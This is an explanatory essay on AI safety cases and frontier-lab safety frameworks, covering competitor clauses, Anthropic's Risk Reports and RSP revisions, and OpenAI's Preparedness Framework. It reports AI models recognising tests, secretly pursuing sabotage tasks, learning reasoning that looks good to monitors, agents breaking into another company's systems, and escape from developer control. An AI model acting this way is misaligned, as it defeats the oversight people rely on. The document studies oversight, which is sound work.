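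The Nimrod fits her description closely. Haddon-Cave (2017) made a similar criticism in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, calling many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies. But he still thought safety cases were "invaluable" when used properly.

Defenders of safety cases mostly answer Leveson by changing what a case has to show. John McDermid and Tim Kelly advised Haddon-Cave that a case should argue that the risks are under control, and say where they are not, instead of arguing that the system is safe. Kelly also wants a skilled critic to challenge every case. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, goes further by requiring the writers themselves to search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each one.

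These are good remedies, but adopting them means accepting much of Leveson's point. They also work only if the critic has time to read the safety case. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser who signed without reading it. An organisation in a hurry can cut the time for criticism and still produce a document of the same length, so a reader should check who tried to refute the case and how long they had.

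### What a safety case for an AI model argues

The top claim for an AI model might be that a company's staff can use it internally for three months without a serious risk of catastrophe. The developer can argue that the model cannot cause that harm, that it has no tendency to try, or that staff would notice and stop it in time. Most cases will combine these arguments.

Unlike a brake, a capable model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The writer of the safety case therefore has to defend the tests as well as their results.

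Companies' safety frameworks have generally required stronger safeguards once a model passes a certain capability level. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that companies also commit to writing safety cases at set points in a model's development and use. They would choose safeguards and revise their frameworks partly according to how much confidence each case deserved, so admitting that an argument was weak would affect both.

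### Anthropic's pilot report of 2025

Anthropic (2025) tried this kind of argument on its model Claude Opus 4 before it began its regular Risk Reports in 2026. The pilot report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

It based this on three claims about Opus 4: the model was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide what it was doing during such tasks, and it probably had no stable dangerous goals. For each claim, the company also asked whether the model could have misled its testers. In one experiment, Opus 4 had to complete a harmless task while secretly completing a harmful one. When it reasoned at length in writing first, it always mentioned the harmful task, which made it easy to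 catch.

Anthropic then examined nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe. It was least able to rule out the model leaking secrets to harm the company, but this was also the route furthest from catastrophe.

In the report, Anthropic acknowledged that it was not confident its tests had drawn out the model's full ability to commit sabotage. Training had probably also discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, which makes that reasoning less useful as evidence. The report's conclusion did not cover two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which had shown worrying signs of recognising tests.

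The pilot report gives a good account of what the safety margin consists of but a weak one of its size. Anthropic named four supports for the margin: the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and a set of incomplete monitoring and security measures. Weakening any one of them could raise the risk substantially. The company could not agree on a probability, so a reader cannot tell how much of the margin a hurried decision would use up.

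Anthropic had its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the draft. Both could read the passages removed from the public version. They agreed with its assessment of the overall level of risk but doubted parts of the argument and the evidence behind it. Anthropic edited the report in response, mainly to clarify it, but the edits added no new safeguards.

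This was more scrutiny than the Nimrod case received. But Opus 4 had not reached the capability level at which Anthropic's policy would have depended on such a report, and no release was waiting for the reviewers' answer. The pilot therefore cannot show what would have happened if the reviewers had disagreed with the conclusion.

### When there is no time for a strong case

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that companies in a race will produce strong safety cases at all. His January 2025 essay, *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*, explains why. By a high-assurance case he means a structured, auditable argument that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe.

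Greenblatt expects companies to fail to make a safety case if AI that outperforms the best human experts arrives within a few years. They would have to protect the model from theft by well-resourced states and show that it was not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals of its own. Both are hard to do quickly, and he thinks a company that could not make the case would probably carry on anyway because its competitors would.

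Greenblatt therefore wants safety researchers to plan for companies that proceed without a strong safety case. In that situation, measures that substantially reduce the risk with modest resources are worth more than an unfinished proof of near-certain safety. Companies should also be open about the remaining danger.

His argument is a forecast, and acting on it too early could help it come true, since a company has less reason to attempt a strong safety case if even safety researchers no longer expect one. But he is probably right that demanding near-certainty gives a hurried company an incentive to overstate its evidence. A safety case that admits a 2% risk is more useful to a regulator than a confident one that hides the same risk.

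### Testing the person who decides

Even an accurate safety case does little good if the person who signs it does not understand it. In the past, a well-made case was fairly good evidence that at least its writers understood the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is changing, because reviewers have less time and AI can now write a coherent case that no human has thought through.

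They propose that the decision-maker write a "Personal Understanding Statement", a small safety case for the claim "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". It covers the system in its setting, the safety argument, the decision and the reasons for framing it that way. For each of these, the decision-maker should be able to trace the reasoning, explain it, predict how it would change in new circumstances, challenge it and say how to revise it. Possible tests include defending the case without help from AI and finding the flaw in a plausible text written by an AI.

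Nobody can master every detail of a complex system, so the decision-maker may rely on experts but has to say where and why. A register lists everything the decision-maker does not fully understand, and whether the decision depends on it. The general who approves the armoured vehicle does not need to know how a factory makes brake pads. But the decision does depend on knowing that the wear data come from a lighter vehicle. A general who does not know this must learn what is missing, give good grounds for trusting someone else's judgment, or decline to make the decision.

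Questions like these might well have exposed the problem with the Nimrod sign-off, because an adviser who has not read the reports cannot predict how the fire risk changes if the pipe is hot throughout the flight.

However, the method has had little practical use so far. Barrett and colleagues applied it to a hypothetical robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots, and to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. They found that working through the method improved the safety argument and the design of the system. They also devised tests for decision-makers but have not yet tried them out, so nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish understanding from careful rehearsal. A busy executive could also have staff, or an AI, write the statement. If there is time for only one part of the procedure, the unaided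 defence in front of a critic is probably the most useful, because the executive cannot delegate it.

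## When do AI companies say they may lower their safeguards?

Greenblatt expects a company without a strong safety case to carry on because its competitors would. Several AI companies have put a similar idea into their safety frameworks, the policies they publish for assessing and limiting severe risks. Under these frameworks, a company may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. Such a clause is like a waiver, but the company sets out the grounds for the exception before it needs one.

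*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined these clauses for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in some way to the risk of their models relative to competitors'. OpenAI had explicit conditions, while Amazon only mentioned comparing a model with "existing tools", which might include other companies' models.

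### Absolute and marginal risk

A system's absolute risk is the total risk it poses, and its marginal risk is the risk it adds to some baseline. For example, a new model might have an absolute risk of 4%, meaning a 4% chance that somebody uses it to cause a major disaster this year. If a rival's model already offers the same help, most of the people who would misuse the new model could use the rival's instead. Releasing the new model might then raise the chance of a disaster by only 0.1 percentage points, which is its marginal risk.

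The answer depends heavily on the baseline. The same model would add close to the full 4 points if compared with the models of 2023, which could not give this help. A company can also use its own previous model or a human expert as the baseline.

Companies have a good reason to use marginal risk. Catastrophes are rare, so their absolute risk is hard to estimate, and it is easier to test whether a new model gives more dangerous help than an old one. Transport engineers similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. But they compare it with an established standard of safety, whereas an AI company may compare itself with its most careless competitor. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company cut its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

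### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed competitor clause. OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It rates a capability as High if the capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, such as the death of thousands of people, and as Critical if it opens an unprecedented route. A model with a High capability normally needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and one with a Critical capability also needs them during development.

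If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that capability on four conditions:

1. It has "rigorously" confirmed that this has happened.
2. It judges that the change would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

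OpenAI rightly keeps its requirements unchanged when there is doubt about the rival's model. Having to acknowledge a change publicly also prevents the company from quietly making an exception, as NASA's managers did with the shuttle's seals.

The fourth condition allows a large reduction in safeguards when a rival's are weak. If OpenAI's filters normally stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 40%, filters that stop 41% would still be more protective than the rival's. Only the second condition could then prevent the reduction, and OpenAI has not said how large a "meaningful" increase is. The clause also has no end date, and OpenAI does not promise to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

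Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Among other factors, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" and reviews any public evidence about other companies' safeguards to assess it. A rival's careless release could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient without anyone invoking the competitor clause, so the four conditions would not apply.

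This April 2025 edition was still in use in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) applied it to a new model, Astra. OpenAI justified the release by citing Astra's own safeguards and did not mention the competitor clause. It had announced in August that it would revise the framework. A newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's legal duties and exists alongside the older framework.

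### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The original version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless "bad actor" being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities.

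The second version, in October 2024, had a much broader exception in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The company reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate it.

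The footnote remained in the May 2025 edition. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not promise to rigorously confirm the rival's position or to stay more protective than the rival. Someone who read only the main text would have thought that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards were not ready. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had described the policy as a public promise not to build or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. They conclude that the footnote made every commitment conditional in principle.

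### What changed in version 3

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and dropped the implied promise to pause. The policy, now in version 3.4 (8 July 2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

The recommendation and Anthropic's own plan differ most clearly for AI that can automate AI research. The recommendation is that a developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make anyone, including a team backed by a powerful state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, and test its models' behaviour and safeguards.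 This plan mostly describes work to be done rather than the result the recommendation calls for, so Anthropic could complete all of it and still have a model that a state could steal.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's starting point has also changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic planned for strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not keep up. It now starts from a lower level and promises stronger safeguards only if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing protections, including filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and promises to maintain or improve them whatever its competitors do.

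The promises that depend on competitors cover three scenarios. In the first two, a "highly capable" model is one that either could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or has dramatically accelerated AI progress by automating research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor will have one soon | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
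| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

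None of these promises covers the race that people worry about most, in which the companies are close together and at least one is careless. Suppose Anthropic and three competitors are all about to build highly capable models, and only two of the competitors can show that theirs are under control. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply, one because not all the competitors have strong safety measures, and the other because Anthropic is not in the lead.

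OpenAI has to prove that a rival is careless before lowering its requirements, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay apply only if it has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. If neither company can find out what its rivals are doing, OpenAI has to keep its safeguards in place, but Anthropic's promises to delay don't apply. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgment. An April 2026 revision clarified that it may pause in other situations too, and the company says it would strongly consider doing so, but it is not obliged to.

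The new policy makes one kind of concealment harder, because Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is small. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the Risk Report containing the assessment.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

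In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a statement that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Williams and colleagues report that it removed that statement in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision, which allows it to lower the security around a model if the model's capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This is one of the better uses of marginal risk, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is no better than one anyone can download.

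Meta's February 2025 framework included a comparison with other models in its definition of danger. A model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies released equally dangerous models, each could cite the other's model as evidence that its own was not unique. Both models could then fall below the threshold, even though a disaster would be far less likely if neither had been released.

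xAI relied on numbers. Its August 2025 framework allowed the release of a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on subjects such as biological weapons. It also required the model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Outsiders can check limits like these, which is a real advantage over "sufficiently minimize". But they measure behaviour in a test and not the chance of harm. If a model answers 1 in 20 dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who rephrases the request 14 times has a better than even chance of getting an answer.

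xAI added a proviso that the expected benefits of a capability might outweigh its risks, as with a model that is useful to cybercriminals but helps defenders more. That can be a sound reason to release a model, as it was for the armoured vehicle. But xAI set no number for the benefits, so a company in a hurry could use the proviso to bypass the numbers it did set.

### The case for keeping pace

The argument for these clauses starts from the fact that the danger to the public depends on every developer. If terrorists can get help from one company's model, another company's filters will stop only those who cannot or do not switch models. Filters and other safeguards also cost money and take time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new internal monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the AI work it monitors.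 A company that adopts such safeguards alone may lose customers and fall behind.

Anthropic goes further and argues that a careful company's pause could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic introduced this argument in version 3.0 of its policy, and said there that the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

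The point about customers and filters is strong where a dangerous capability is already easy to get. Anthropic's larger claim is harder to assess because it depends on a forecast of what competitors would do during a pause and how much good the careful company would do by staying ahead. The forecast may be right, but the company making it earns more if it decides to continue, which is a reason to have someone else check it.

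### How well the argument holds up

Before lowering its safeguards on these grounds, a company needs to know what a rival's model can do and how well the rival has protected it. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can usually know this, because some safeguards are kept secret and a rival may exaggerate its model's abilities in a press release. If a company overestimates the rival's capabilities or underestimates its safeguards, an unjustified reduction in the company's own safeguards would look harmless.

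Companies struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them. More than nine months later, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite considerable effort that included a large randomised trial. If a company can't settle the question in that time with full access to its own model, a confident judgment about a rival's model is unlikely to be reliable.

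Even an accurate comparison would not show how much risk a company adds by lowering its safeguards. Lowering them adds little risk of deliberate misuse only if attackers know about the rival's dangerous model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Switching between two chatbots is usually easy, but running a downloadable model can take expensive hardware and technical skill. An attacker might also use one model to plan an attack and the other to write the code. Williams and colleagues think a second dangerous model would probably add some risk.

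The argument is even weaker for accidents, because their number grows with the number of users. Suppose a careless company's chatbot gives bad health advice that seriously harms one user in a million each year. With 100 million users, it would cause 100 such injuries a year. If a second company with 50 million different users then lowers its safeguards to the same level, it would cause another 50, bringing the total to 150.

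The risk of losing control also grows with the number of models. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. Two escaped models might also exchange code or reinforce each other's harmful behaviour, and so do more harm together than they would separately.

Small increases in risk also add up, as the army's five skipped checks did. Williams and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which this could happen across the whole industry without anyone noticing. Suppose each decision to lower a safeguard raises the total risk by 2%. The first decision takes the risk from 100 units to 102, and the next company uses 102 as its baseline and takes it to 104.04. After 20 such decisions, the total is 100 × 1.02²⁰, or about 149 units, without any company having added more than 2%.

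A fixed baseline would reveal the increase. If the companies had agreed at the start that total risk must not rise by more than 10%, the fifth decision would have broken the limit. OpenAI does something similar when it compares a model with the tools available in 2021 to measure how much the model helps a novice make a biological weapon. However, its competitor clause reintroduces a moving baseline.

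Standards could also fall all at once, if one company abandons a safeguard and several others respond within weeks by lowering theirs. People would at least notice that, while twenty small reductions over three years might never make the news.

### The dispute over version 3

Karnofsky led the development of version 3 and has defended it at length. He argues that the old policy put Anthropic's staff under pressure to find that a model had not crossed one of the higher thresholds, because otherwise the company would have had to meet very demanding requirements or stop. He also thinks some of the expected protections, including security against the most capable states, are impossible to achieve in time without a pause that might last years. In his view, pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

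He credits the old policy with pushing Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, by making many teams cooperate on a difficult but achievable goal. The new policy is supposed to keep up that pressure through the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, although they are not binding. He also regrets that the first version gave such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

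Critics regard that impression as a promise. Some recall Anthropic employees telling them repeatedly that the policy bound the company, and some say people made career decisions because of it. They accept that a company may revise its policy as it learns, but they expected revisions to the details of the safeguards, not to the promise to stop without them. In their view, a company isn't committed to a policy it can rewrite when the policy becomes hard to keep. Mulloy's launch constraint had the same defect, since the manager who imposed it could also waive it.

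Karnofsky replies that he always expected fundamental changes to such a new kind of policy, and that the original idea included exceptions. In 2023, METR suggested that companies could reserve the right to continue if less careful competitors rushed ahead. But a company using that exception was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its development was no longer safe. The exception supports his claim that the pledge was never meant to be absolute, but it also supports the critics, because Anthropic could have kept the old policy until it needed the exception and then made that announcement. Karnofsky concedes that waiting would not obviously have been wrong, but he thought staff needed achievable goals sooner.

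Williams and Freund, two GovAI researchers, disliked version 3 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, and a report in which Anthropic admits high risk may not be. But they doubted even before the change that Anthropic would pause. They prefer an open explanation to a promise with an exception, because the exception would tempt the company to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not.

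### An honest warning or a pledge that might fail?

The central question is whether the public is better off with a company that admits it may proceed or with one that pledges to stop but probably would not. Governments can plan around the admission. A minister who believes that companies will stop on their own has less reason to pass a law, and would learn otherwise too late if a race were already under way. Staff can also report a danger more freely if the report does not automatically halt their employer's work.

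A pledge can do some good even if the company would eventually break it. Until then, safety staff can use it to argue for time and money, as they did with Anthropic's protections against biological misuse. Breaking the pledge would also embarrass the company, which may lead it to wait when the decision is close. A company that has already said it may proceed avoids this embarrassment, because proceeding is consistent with its policy.

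In the summer of 2026, OpenAI provided some evidence that a company would slow down alone. It stopped some training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems and it found signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. It also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, by which time it had put new safety and security requirements in place. So a leading company will accept weeks of delay without waiting for its competitors to do the same. But OpenAI had just had a serious public incident, and a few weeks is far less than the years that Karnofsky fears.

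Companies can also make smaller promises that they are likely to keep under pressure. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or require its board's approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. Neither promise would require Anthropic to stop while its competitors continued, so it could not use competition as an excuse for breaking either one.

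## What have AI companies put on record when deciding to proceed?

Anthropic no longer promises to stop when its safeguards are not ready, so its Risk Reports are now the main public account of why it goes ahead. OpenAI explains its decisions for each model in blog posts and system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. In the summer of 2026, both companies went ahead with models that had known weaknesses, and both discovered dangers that nobody had put on record.

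### The rules for a Risk Report

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as they stood on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly available model and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

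For each threat, Anthropic must present evidence of what its models can do and how they behave, describe its safeguards, and analyse the absolute risk that remains. It then gives an overall assessment and a "risk-benefit determination" explaining whether and why the benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic must also report where its safeguards departed, even temporarily, from what its previous report described. If it began using a riskier model internally between reports, it must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. A rule like this would have helped with the space shuttle's neglected waivers.

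When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis rather than wait for its next report. It did this for Mythos Preview in April 2026. For a model that only its own staff use, the deadline is 30 days after the company determines that the model poses significantly greater risks, so staff may have been using it for weeks before the public reads anything about it.

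A company that relies on marginal risk should explain its decision more fully. If Anthropic thinks the industry's absolute risk is high and proceeds partly because competitors' models are just as dangerous, it must explain what it knows about those models and how the comparison affected its conclusion. It must also list the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

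### Two signatures

Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it and decide what it means for the company's plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report only after that, but they must also approve it if marginal risk is a major factor in the decision to proceed.

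The US military requires a more senior signature for a larger risk, whereas Anthropic's required signatures depend on the kind of argument a report makes. The same two people at Anthropic could approve a report that found hardly any risk or one that admitted a high absolute risk but argued that the models' benefits justified it, as long as the argument made no comparison with competitors. One of them, the chief executive, is also responsible for the company's commercial success, much as the Air Force executives who sign for serious risks are responsible for the schedule.

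Anthropic must get outside review of a report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has also cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. A highly capable model is one that could take over AI research or dramatically speed it up. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand a review in other cases.

Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But they receive the report at about the same time as the board and the trust, so the decision to go ahead can come before the review. Anthropic would like the review to come first and may require this later.

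### The February 2026 report and METR's review

In February, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, following a pilot report the previous year. Most of it concerns Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk of their helping with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risk of help with new kinds of weapon low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

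On this basis, Anthropic concluded that its development and release of models to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test". The formal determination is two sentences in a report of about 100 pages, and the reasons come in the pages before it. Anthropic counts the good it can do as a leading AI company, such as offering discounts to nonprofits, developing safety techniques that others can copy, and giving governments credible advice. But it acknowledges that its progress may help other developers build dangerous models sooner, and it could not say whether faster AI development raises or lowers the total risk.

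These are benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier at all, and they have little bearing on whether it should release a particular model now or in three months. A three-month delay might have left most of them intact, and the determination contains no estimate of what would have been lost by waiting. Anthropic wrote that the benefits would need more discussion if the risks rose, which is a fair reason for brevity as long as the low risk ratings are right.

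METR (2026) examined one of those ratings, for automated research. Its reviewers agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the report's evidence was not enough to show it. Some of that evidence came from an internal survey about the use of the model. METR criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A more basic problem was that the argument focused on full automation. AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, and METR thought this could be dangerous too.

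If METR had seen only the report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. A lack of such reports is meaningful evidence only after many people have used a model for a while, and Opus 4.6 had been in use for about three months when METR published its review on 8 May. Anthropic's decision therefore looks sound partly because of evidence that Anthropic did not have at the time.

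Anthropic knew this was a weak point. In February it had written that confidently ruling out dangerous levels of automated research was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). METR expected its comments to lead Anthropic to revise the public report. The review was therefore useful for correcting the record of the decision, but it could not have changed the decision itself.

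### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The blogger thezvi (2026) quotes it at length in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing several recent incidents in which AI models had misbehaved during tests of their hacking ability. The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it had become less sure of them.

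By contrast, thezvi thought that "very low" would have been misleading and was inclined to say "medium". The dispute is hard to settle because the ratings have no strict definitions. The US military's matrix comes with example probabilities, but a move from "very low" to "low" at Anthropic could mean that the risk has doubled or that it has grown a hundredfold.

Anthropic put numbers on one threat, a catastrophe caused by a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. According to thezvi, it estimated that each well-resourced group has a 1% to 10% chance of trying to make such a weapon, each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a finished weapon has a 5% to 20% chance per decade of being used, on purpose or by accident. Multiplying the top figures gives 1 in 500 for each group, so ten such groups would bring the chance to 1 in 50, the report's high estimate. The low estimate is 1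 in 20,000. The two differ by a factor of 400, but readers can see each step and dispute it separately. For example, thezvi thinks the 5% to 20% range is far too low, given how often accidents happen with dangerous materials.

The report also shows how Anthropic decided to use a new model, which it calls Model 2, internally before testing was finished. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, but according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it is not slowing its AI development more broadly. Model 2 has not been through the full set of pre-release tests. Before staff began using it, Anthropic held a much shorter review that consisted mostly of discussions among the people responsible and relied mainly on evidence from earlier versions of the model. To compensate, Anthropic first limited the model to parts of the company with better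 controls.

Model 2's results on one test are more informative than the word "low", because a reader can use them to estimate part of the safety margin. The test measures how many difficult problems from Anthropic's own past work a model can diagnose. The company thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, so about three more gains of that size would reach 85%. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, which lowers that model's score and makes the gain look larger than it was.

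### The filters that were not running

The most serious disclosure concerned Anthropic's filters meant to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on any chats with the outside contractors Anthropic pays to talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

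The cause was a marker meant for internal use, which turned off blocking and logging, so Anthropic's reviewers had no record of flagged conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about. The company wrote that somebody planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

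After discovering the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 of the testers' conversations. They found no clear misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either good or bad purposes. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap led to harm. The findings are fairly reassuring, but they depend on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations among many millions.

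Nobody had accepted the risk of running without these filters, because nobody responsible knew they were off. The two people who approved the February report had approved a low estimate that assumed the filters worked. The Nimrod's safety case made the same kind of error by including a fire suppression system that did not exist. In both cases, someone needed to check that the safeguard was there, which more signatures would not have done. For the filters, that could have meant sending a forbidden question through every route into the model to see whether it was blocked.

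Once it knew of the gap, Anthropic reassessed the risk, as the US military standard prescribes for a newly discovered hazard. It now rates the risk that its models posed in February as "low" instead of the "very low" it published then, and acknowledges that the February report had not considered the contractors' platforms. It also concluded that other gaps of this kind are more likely than it had thought. This is a sensible way to treat unidentified risk, because a company can leave a larger margin for gaps it cannot list.

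The report gives good grounds for that conclusion. A few contractors had used a flaw to access models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview without biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and blocked this access the same day. In several training runs, the company had also mistakenly let a model's written reasoning affect its reward, including in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less reliable evidence of what the model is doing. More than once, Anthropic believed it had fixed nearly all such errors and then found others.

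### A threshold that moved

In February, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon covered AI that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced expert teams create them. The company wrote that its models lacked this ability. In May, it changed the threshold to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. By August, The Next Web reports, Anthropic thought its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

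Under the February wording, the August finding might well have put the models over the threshold. Anthropic would then have had to discuss in the report whether it met its own recommendation for that level, which is to have safeguards that even a well-funded team could not reliably defeat. The company said in May that the new wording more closely fits the danger it has in mind. This may be true, since a model can save an expert time without making a new weapon possible. But the change looks uncomfortably like what happened with the O-rings, where the limit for acceptable damage rose as the damage got worse.

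thezvi argues that companies should sometimes be able to loosen a rule, because otherwise they would never dare to adopt a strict one. He thinks they should need much stronger reasons when a model is already close to the limit. As a simple precaution, companies could assess each model under both the old and new wording for at least one report, so readers can see whether the model or the rule changed.

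### Claude reviews the report on Claude

Anthropic also asked one of its models, Mythos 5, to check a section of the draft. It let the model search internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the section left out or misrepresented anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, the model first pointed out its conflict of interest, then described the section as candid and largely faithful.

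The review found one passage more reassuring than the full record supported. It noted that a system for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly, and that some tests had leaked into that data. It considered one incident among the most informative about the models' behaviour, and objected that Anthropic had removed all mention of it instead of publishing a less detailed version. The review also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the misalignment rating.

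Anthropic called these criticisms fair and published them. It said some would have been worth addressing in greater detail with more time, but it went ahead with the report as it stood. This was a good decision because an outsider learns more from a report with unanswered criticism attached than from a polished one. The objection about the missing incident remains, and only someone with access to the full version can judge whether Anthropic was right to remove the incident.

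A model's review cannot replace an independent one. If Claude's judgment had a hidden flaw, the same flaw could affect its review. The trust had been able to demand an outside review since April but did not request one for the August report. An outside review was not compulsory either, because Anthropic judged its models to be below the "highly capable" level. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

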